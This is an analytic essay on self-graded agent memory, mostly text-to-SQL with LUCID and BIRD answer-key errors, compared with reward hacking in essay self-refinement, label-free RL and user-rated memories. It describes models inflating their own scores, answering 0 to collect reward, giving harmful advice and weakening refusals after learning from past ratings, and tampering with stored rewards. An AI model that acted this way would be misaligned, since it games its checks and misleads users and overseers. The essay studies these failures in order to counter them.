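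Demoting a correct example is likely to do more harm when correct examples are rare. If the shop's bank holds 20 correct queries for counting customers, demoting one does little harm. But if that query is the only one, the agent loses its only trusted pattern for that kind of question, and its planner may even treat the correct query as a mistake to avoid.

### Three checks for SQL

LUCID, the correction method that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, lowers the score of any memory that a check flags. The check was evidence retrieval for the factual bank and three much simpler tests for the text-to-SQL agent. None of the three tests needs a model call or a reference query.

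1. The *execution* test flags a query that produces an error, runs for more than 30 seconds, or gives different results when run twice.
2. The *degeneracy* test flags a query that returns no rows or only missing values when the question expects an answer.
3. The *literal* test flags a query that filters on a name or similar text that doesn't appear in the question.

The third test checks for values carelessly copied from memory. If the manager asks about Norway and the query still filters on `'Austria'`, the agent probably took the value from the old example. But a strict text comparison would also flag a correct filter on `'Norway'` if the question were about "Norwegian customers", because the word "Norway" doesn't appear in it.

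When a test flags an episode, LUCID changes the episode's stored score from 1 to 0 but leaves the query in the bank, where the planner can still read it as an example of a failed attempt.

The Austrian query without `DISTINCT` passes the literal test as well as the other two, because it filters only on the country and year the manager mentioned, so LUCID would leave its score at 1. Mistakes of this general kind are common. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) attributes 36.1% of the errors it examined on BIRD to a misreading of the question or the database. That study used older models, and replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o removed between half and four fifths of these errors.

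Judged against BIRD's reference queries, 90% of the memories LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all the agent's memories. At that precision, demoting flagged memories should help unless a wrong demotion does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The 90% figure seems to include episodes that the self-grader had already marked as failures, where a flag changes nothing, so precision could be lower among the trusted memories, where it matters.

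Asadolahi and colleagues say the tests find only a small share of the errors, but don't give a figure. They report 649 flags from three banks. If each bank covered all 1,534 questions, the tests found about 28% of the wrong queries. If the tests were also as likely to flag a wrong query that the self-grader had passed as one it had rejected, the correction would reduce bank corruption from 42% to about 35%, before counting any improvement in later answers.

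*SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 14 warning signals on queries from three text-to-SQL systems. A signal for abnormal query results had the same combination of high precision and low coverage. It was correct 98% to 100% of the time but found only 7% to 37% of the errors, depending on the system. A signal for unnecessarily complicated joins was correct only 55% to 74% of the time, partly because a redundant join often leaves the result unchanged.

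### The effect on answers

Asadolahi and colleagues ran the text-to-SQL agent without memory, with self-graded memory and with LUCID's corrected scores, each on the same two random orders of the 1,534 BIRD questions.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

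Self-graded memory did slightly better than no memory, even though 42% of its trusted memories were wrong. Correcting the scores added 2.9 percentage points on average, or about 44 right answers. The 95% confidence intervals for this improvement were 0.2 to 3.6 points for the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 points for the second.

The size of the improvement is plausible. Before the correction, about 35% of all memories were wrong but trusted. If the tests demoted 28% of these, that share would fall by about 10 points. With the measured coupling of 0.38, the error rate would then fall by almost 4 points. The observed fall was somewhat smaller, at 2.9 points, as we would expect if question difficulty explains part of the coupling.

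The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. The gain was twice as large for the second order as for the first, and a third order could produce a gain outside the range of these two. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* reports that the gains claimed for several agents with memory shrank when researchers repeated the runs and shuffled the tasks. Much of the original benefit had come from a default order that happened to work like a curriculum. LUCID's test avoids that problem because it used shuffled questions, but two orders are too few to show how stable the gain is.

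### Mistakes in BIRD's answer key

All of these SQL figures depend on BIRD's reference queries, many of which are wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined 498 questions from an official subset of the development set with the help of an AI reviewer and found errors in 52.8%. They also corrected 48 of 100 questions randomly sampled from the full development set of 1,534, by changing the question or the query.

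In the sample, 12 answers from CHESS, a text-to-SQL system, changed from wrong to right when only the reference query was corrected. In five of these, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. A second system had made the same mistake as the annotators on two of the questions, so its wrong answers had counted as right.

After the corrections, the accuracy of 16 text-to-SQL systems changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. On average, about 16 of a system's 100 answers changed from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong.

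The text-to-SQL agent's absolute accuracy, its measured leniency and LUCID's precision are therefore unreliable. Some of the answers that the self-grader passed and the key marked wrong may have been right. The comparison between corrected and uncorrected memory is safer because both agents were scored against the same faulty key. But a shift of 2.9 points is small compared with the changes that Jin and Zhu observed, and the correction could look better or worse under an accurate key. Rescoring the saved queries on the corrected questions would help, but 19 of the 48 corrections changed the question itself, so the agent would have to answer those again.

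### Is memory the right place for these checks?

Asadolahi and colleagues do not say whether the self-grader sees what a query returned. If it saw only the SQL, LUCID's gain may come partly from having information that the self-grader lacked, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by adding the error message or result to the self-grader's prompt.

If the grader did see the result, it must have passed some queries that failed or came back empty, because otherwise LUCID would have had few scores to change. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the tests are independent of the self-grade because they measure the program's behaviour instead of the model's beliefs. But a grader that sees the same output could be misled by the same evidence, which would make its errors less independent of the tests' errors than they assume. They did not measure the correlation between the two kinds of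 error on SQL.

The agent could also use the tests before it replies to the manager, and try again if a query crashes or returns nothing. This could improve the answer even without a memory, and would also keep some faulty queries out of the bank.

The closest evidence comes from SQLens, a system that uses its signals to repair queries. It raised accuracy on BIRD by 3.5 points for a basic prompt, 4.0 for the MAC-SQL system and 1.8 for CHESS. When the model reviewed its own query without these signals, the gains were between zero and 0.8 points. DIN-SQL, a weaker system, gained 20.5 points with the signals and 15.1 with self-review alone.

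These gains are similar in size to LUCID's, though the comparison is loose. Gong and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many more signals, some of which came from a language model. They also allowed several rounds of repair, which required extra model calls, while LUCID's tests need none.

A proper control would compare four versions of the text-to-SQL agent: one without the tests, one that uses them only to retry flagged queries before answering, one that uses them only to correct stored scores, and one that does both. Comparing the last version with the retry-only version would show whether correcting the scores adds any benefit beyond retrying. If it doesn't, there is little reason to correct them. The developer should also report the number of model calls, since each retry adds some.

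### Checks for other agents

Asadolahi and colleagues list similar tests for agents that write code, do research or use tools. None of these tests requires knowing the right answer, but each can miss serious mistakes.

| Agent | Check | Example of a mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program compiles, runs and passes type checks | It sorts customers by name when the user asked for date |
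| Code | The output has a required property, such as containing every item from the input | It has that property but lacks another that nobody tested |
| Research | The cited page exists and supports the claim | The page is out of date |
| Research | Several sources agree | They all copied the same wrong figure |
| Tool use | The request has the required format | It books a valid ticket for the wrong day |
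| Tool use | Repeating the call gives the same result | It looks up the wrong account both times |

Some of these checks also raise false alarms. A correct program may fail because a package is missing, and a sound citation may link to a page that is temporarily offline. Developers should measure the precision of each check separately, because an average across several good checks can obscure a poor one. Repeating a call can also cause harm, for example by buying a second ticket, so that check should be run in a test environment.

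A more specific test could find the mistake in the Austrian query. In a copy of the shop's database, a program gives Anna a fourth order in 2025 and runs the query again. The number of customers who placed an order is still 3, so a correct query's result doesn't change. The result of the query without `DISTINCT` rises from 5 to 6. The program can detect the error from this change without being given the correct answer, 3.

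The model that wrote the faulty query might even suggest this test, because it treats the query as a count of customers and would predict the same result after the change. Jin and Zhu changed the data for a related reason in six of their 100 examples, where a wrong query had happened to return the right result. But adding a new Austrian customer with one order would not catch the fault, because the results of both queries would rise by one, as expected.

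## Comparison with reward hacking in systems that grade themselves

Self-assigned scores can also rise above real quality in systems without a long-term memory, such as models that edit their own essays or train on their own votes. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Whether the term also covers a self-graded memory depends on the definition.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from a true reward and a proxy for it. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the reward it earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

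$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1, while one that cleans the other two rooms gets 0, although its work is worth twice as much. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan gets a higher proxy reward than a plan that is worth more.

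Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can include random choices, a pair of rewards avoids hackability only when both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect grade is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether a system moves towards the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search process that produces a series of policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward.

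### Does a self-graded memory qualify?

The agent's weights stay fixed, so each state of its memory bank defines a different policy. The proxy reward is the share of answers that the grader passes, and the true reward is the share that are right. If the agent's error rate is $e$, and the grader passes right answers at rate $s$ (its sensitivity) and wrong ones at rate $\ell$ (its leniency), the pass rate is $s - e(s-\ell)$. When the grader is equally lenient with every kind of mistake and $s > \ell$, fewer errors always mean more passes. Such a grader would inflate many scores but would not be hackable, because it would still rank the banks correctly.

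Real graders are more lenient with some mistakes than with others. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right queries, 30% of those with careless slips, and 95% of those that count orders instead of customers. Two invented banks could then lead to these answers:

| | Right | Slips | Orders counted as customers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 66% |
| Bank B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 86% |

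The grader prefers Bank B, although it leads to fewer right answers, so this self-grade is hackable.

The argument for calling the process reward hacking is that retrieval and the planner's trust both favour answers that passed, so each new episode tends to resemble earlier passes. That is optimisation in the broad sense, even though the weights don't change. Asadolahi and colleagues take this view and treat score inflation as a form of reward misalignment. When Xiong's intrusion-detection agent deleted memories on a judge's advice, the judge approved more answers and fewer of them were right, as this view predicts.

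The argument against calling this reward hacking is that nothing in the text-to-SQL agent searches for flaws in the grader. The grader can pass a wrong query by mistake, and the agent can then use that query as an example simply because it is relevant. At the measured leniency and sensitivity, the grader would pass 83.3% of the answers from the agent without memory and 83.6% of those from the agent with self-graded memory. This small difference is little sign of optimisation against the grader, though the calculation assumes that the grader is equally likely to pass either agent's mistakes.

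Another definition compares the result with a starting point. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy has to correlate with the true reward, and reward hacking occurs when optimising it gives a worse true result than some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition for a hackable proxy as

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

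where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the best policy according to the proxy. This demands less of a proxy than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, since a reversal between two policies is harmless if the optimised one still beats the base.

The text-to-SQL agent shows no reward hacking if the memory-free agent is the baseline, because self-graded memory made it slightly more accurate. Xiong's driving agent looks more like a case of reward hacking, since it did worse after storing attempts that an LLM had approved than it did with its original memory bank.

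Inflated scores therefore make reward hacking possible but do not prove it. A developer can check for it by tracking the pass rate and the accuracy on a labelled sample over time. If the pass rate rises while accuracy falls, the loop is optimising the grade at the expense of the task. If neither changes much, the bank may still contain many mistakes that did not come from reward hacking.

### A model that edits and marks its own essays

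Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that scores diverged from quality within a single conversation. A model acting as the judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as the author, then used the feedback to rewrite the essay. It repeated this process for five rounds on each of 23 essays that people had originally written.

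Three human annotators scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose far above the annotators'. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. In one published example, the first rewrite mostly rephrased the student's sentences, yet the judge raised its marks from 5 to 8 for detail and from 6 to 7 for originality.

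The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the earlier conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange between author and judge, not just from using a model as a judge.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human annotators' scores depended more on whether the author and the judge saw the same context than on how much they saw. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds. The scores diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the judge and the annotators both saw continued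 improvement.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human scores for its later essays rose. The study is small, both models are now old, and the same model always wrote and judged each essay. A newer experiment by Khullar and colleagues on software patches gives some support to the finding about context.

Park and Choi report a longer loop from a real deployment that ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. At first the agent judged its own progress and accepted every cycle it evaluated, while real outcomes stagnated. Its behaviour changed after the developers based the reward on those outcomes. Park and Choi present this only as motivation for their controlled experiment, because a single deployment cannot establish the cause.

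In the essay task, the inflated score disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent that saved the final essay and its score would carry the error into later tasks. For the text-to-SQL agent, the result suggests that the developer should hide the four old queries from the grader as well as the plan. A test would be needed to show whether this helps with SQL as much as with essays.

### Training a model on its own votes

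In *label-free reinforcement learning*, the model generates the rewards that change its own weights. A common method is majority voting. The model answers the same maths problem many times, for example 32, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new test problems as before training. On two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward jumped. By then, the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every question.

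*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and another the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's reasoning reached the right results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but its final answer to both questions was 0. Since all its attempts agreed on 0, each received the full reward.

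The pattern also occurs with rewards other than majority voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five self-assigned rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With majority voting, the reward kept rising as accuracy on the test problems fell. Even with the most stable settings tested, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward for the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total probability. Rewards for low uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

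An idealised update shows why the reward cannot correct the model. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best policy for this reward has a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three such updates, provided it remains the majority answer. The formula applies equally to right and wrong answers. Each step of real training moves the percentage in the same direction, but only part of this distance.

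He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial top answer, whether or not that answer was right.

Researchers use "reward hacking" for two different failures in systems that grade themselves. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the term covers any case in which voting reinforces a wrong answer that the model already favoured. The model makes an honest mistake and learns to repeat it, much as with the query without `DISTINCT`. The second failure is that of the model that always answered 0, which had worked out the right result and then replaced it with an answer that earned more reward. This is much closer to exploiting the grader.

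A self-graded memory is probably less prone to this second failure. In majority voting, the model's own answers set the standard, so the standard changes whenever the model does. The text-to-SQL agent's grader has fixed weights and reads each query, so it would probably reject the agent's answers if they were the same for every question. When Shafayat and colleagues collected the votes once, from the model before training, and used them as permanent labels, training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. If a memory stored only answers that agreed with its existing records, the standard would again change as the records did.

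Training by majority vote also resembles the repeated-question experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the first few answers often decided what the store would contain. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this training as a race between the leading answers, whose outcome is random even when each update is small.

Collapse is not inevitable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a maths competition, its attempts at nearly every problem converged on one answer, but it remained accurate. They attribute this to the reward no longer changing the weights once all the attempts agree. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when label-free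 training works.

### When customers supply the ratings

A memory can also cause an agent to act wrongly when someone else grades the agent's work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that remember which actions earned good feedback. Its 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a set of past actions with their feedback, followed by a new request for which the highly rated kind of action would be wrong.

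In one case, a medical agent's memory favoured calm reassurance, and when a user reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. Across the 40 cases, leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, followed the past ratings against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. Without the memory, none of the seven models did so in any case.

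Shao and colleagues call this *deployment-time reward hacking*. It fits the formal definition well, because one action can earn a higher rating than another while serving real interests less well. For example, a customer may truthfully give five stars for a refund that the shop had no reason to pay. The rating accurately records the customer's satisfaction but is a poor measure of whether the agent acted well, so checking that the customer really gave it would not help.

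The test cases were meant to expose the problem, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often it occurs in practice. The researchers also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. According to the logs, the agent had received a high rating shortly before for granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. A single run cannot establish that this rating caused the change, but it shows that such a memory can go wrong abruptly.

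Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate of harmful choices in the test cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction makes the agent rely less on its memory but does not correct the ratings, so useful memories may lose some influence too.

### Undoing a memory or a weight update

A stored faulty SQL query affects new answers only when the agent retrieves it. An update to the weights can affect every task, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* links this sharing to collapse. Removing the part of the update that different problems had in common eliminated the collapse, and restoring that part brought it back.

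The damage can spread to other subjects. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on maths with their own confidence as the reward also became worse at programming and at a test of general knowledge after the training collapsed. Models trained by majority vote kept roughly the same scores on those tests, perhaps because their failure mostly affected the final answer and left the reasoning intact.

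Training on flawed rewards can also improve a model's answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model nevertheless began to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before. An auditor who examined only the rewards on the training problems would have missed the improvement.

Memories that an agent reads on every task can also affect its behavior on tasks very different from the ones that produced them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent draw general strategies from software repairs, then gave it those strategies when it received requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nothing had rewarded it for accepting such requests.

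Mistakes stored in memory are much easier to undo than mistakes trained into a model's weights. A developer can inspect a record, correct its score, delete it or restore an earlier copy of the memory bank. Deleting a record may leave behind queries or lessons derived from it, but those are also separate entries that someone can find. The weights have no separate entry for one bad answer. A developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model, but this also discards anything useful it learned afterwards.

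It is therefore important to stop training at the right time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, and used them to find when performance peaked. The version they selected also scored close to the training run's best on the other test sets. A developer can use a small labelled sample in the same way for a memory bank, and can then keep the good entries written after the peak.

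Results from Shao and colleagues illustrate the difference. In the 40 rating cases, harmful choices fell to zero without the memory. After a different model had trained on tasks it had generated, additional safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. The two experiments measured different behaviour, and more safety training might have helped further, so the figures are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

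A developer who later trains a model on its stored episodes would lose this advantage. Any faulty queries in the bank would influence the weights, and deleting them from the bank afterwards would not reverse the training.

### Four cases compared

| Case | Who grades | What the process favours | Where the error persists | Does it grow? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-graded SQL memory (Asadolahi and colleagues) | The same model in a separate call | Answers like those that passed | The memory bank | Possibly, but the evidence is weak | Correct or delete the record and its descendants |
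| Essay editing (Pan and colleagues) | The same model as judge | Higher scores from the judge | The conversation | Yes, over a few rounds with GPT-3.5 | Start a new conversation |
| Label-free training (Shafayat and colleagues; He and colleagues) | The model's votes or confidence | Agreement or certainty | The weights | Often until collapse on large problem sets | Return to an earlier version |
| Memory of ratings (Shao and colleagues) | Users | Actions with good past ratings | The memory bank | It can worsen suddenly | Remove the misleading memories |

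Asadolahi and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that self-graded memory is unusual in combining three features: the agent causes the error itself, no labels are available, and reuse makes the error worse. Their table lists reward hacking as having neither of the first two. That may be true of training with a developer-written reward, but reward hacking in essay editing and label-free training has both. The memory bank differs more clearly in that its errors outlast the conversation and remain in separate records that a developer can correct.

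### Outside checks can fail too

He et al. recommend rewards from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or checking a formal proof, and report that early experiments with such rewards did not show the usual collapse. They argue that a compiler does not become a weaker check as the model improves. But the compiler tests only some of what the user wants, and a better model may find more ways to satisfy it without doing the task.

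Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to have succeeded. They also report an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind the essay study. In that experiment, optimising hand-written rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A check that grades SQL without a reference answer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manager asks which customers in Iceland ordered in 2025, and none did. The correct query returns no rows, so a check for empty results would flag it. A query without the year filter might return two customers who ordered in 2023 and pass. If the agent retries until a query passes, or retrieves the queries with the highest scores, it may start leaving out filters whenever a correct result would be empty.

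An agent might also interfere with the check itself. Skalse and colleagues treat this *reward tampering*, which includes changing the computer memory that stores the reward, as a special case of reward hacking. A bank of scored episodes is an obvious target if the agent has general permission to edit it. A developer can reduce this risk by letting only a separate program write the scores.

Park and Choi took similar precautions with their simulated customers. They isolated the simulator from the agent, confirmed at the start of each run that the agent could not reach it, and searched for leaks in every cycle. Such isolation would not prevent the mistake in the Iceland query, because that mistake passes through the agent's ordinary output.
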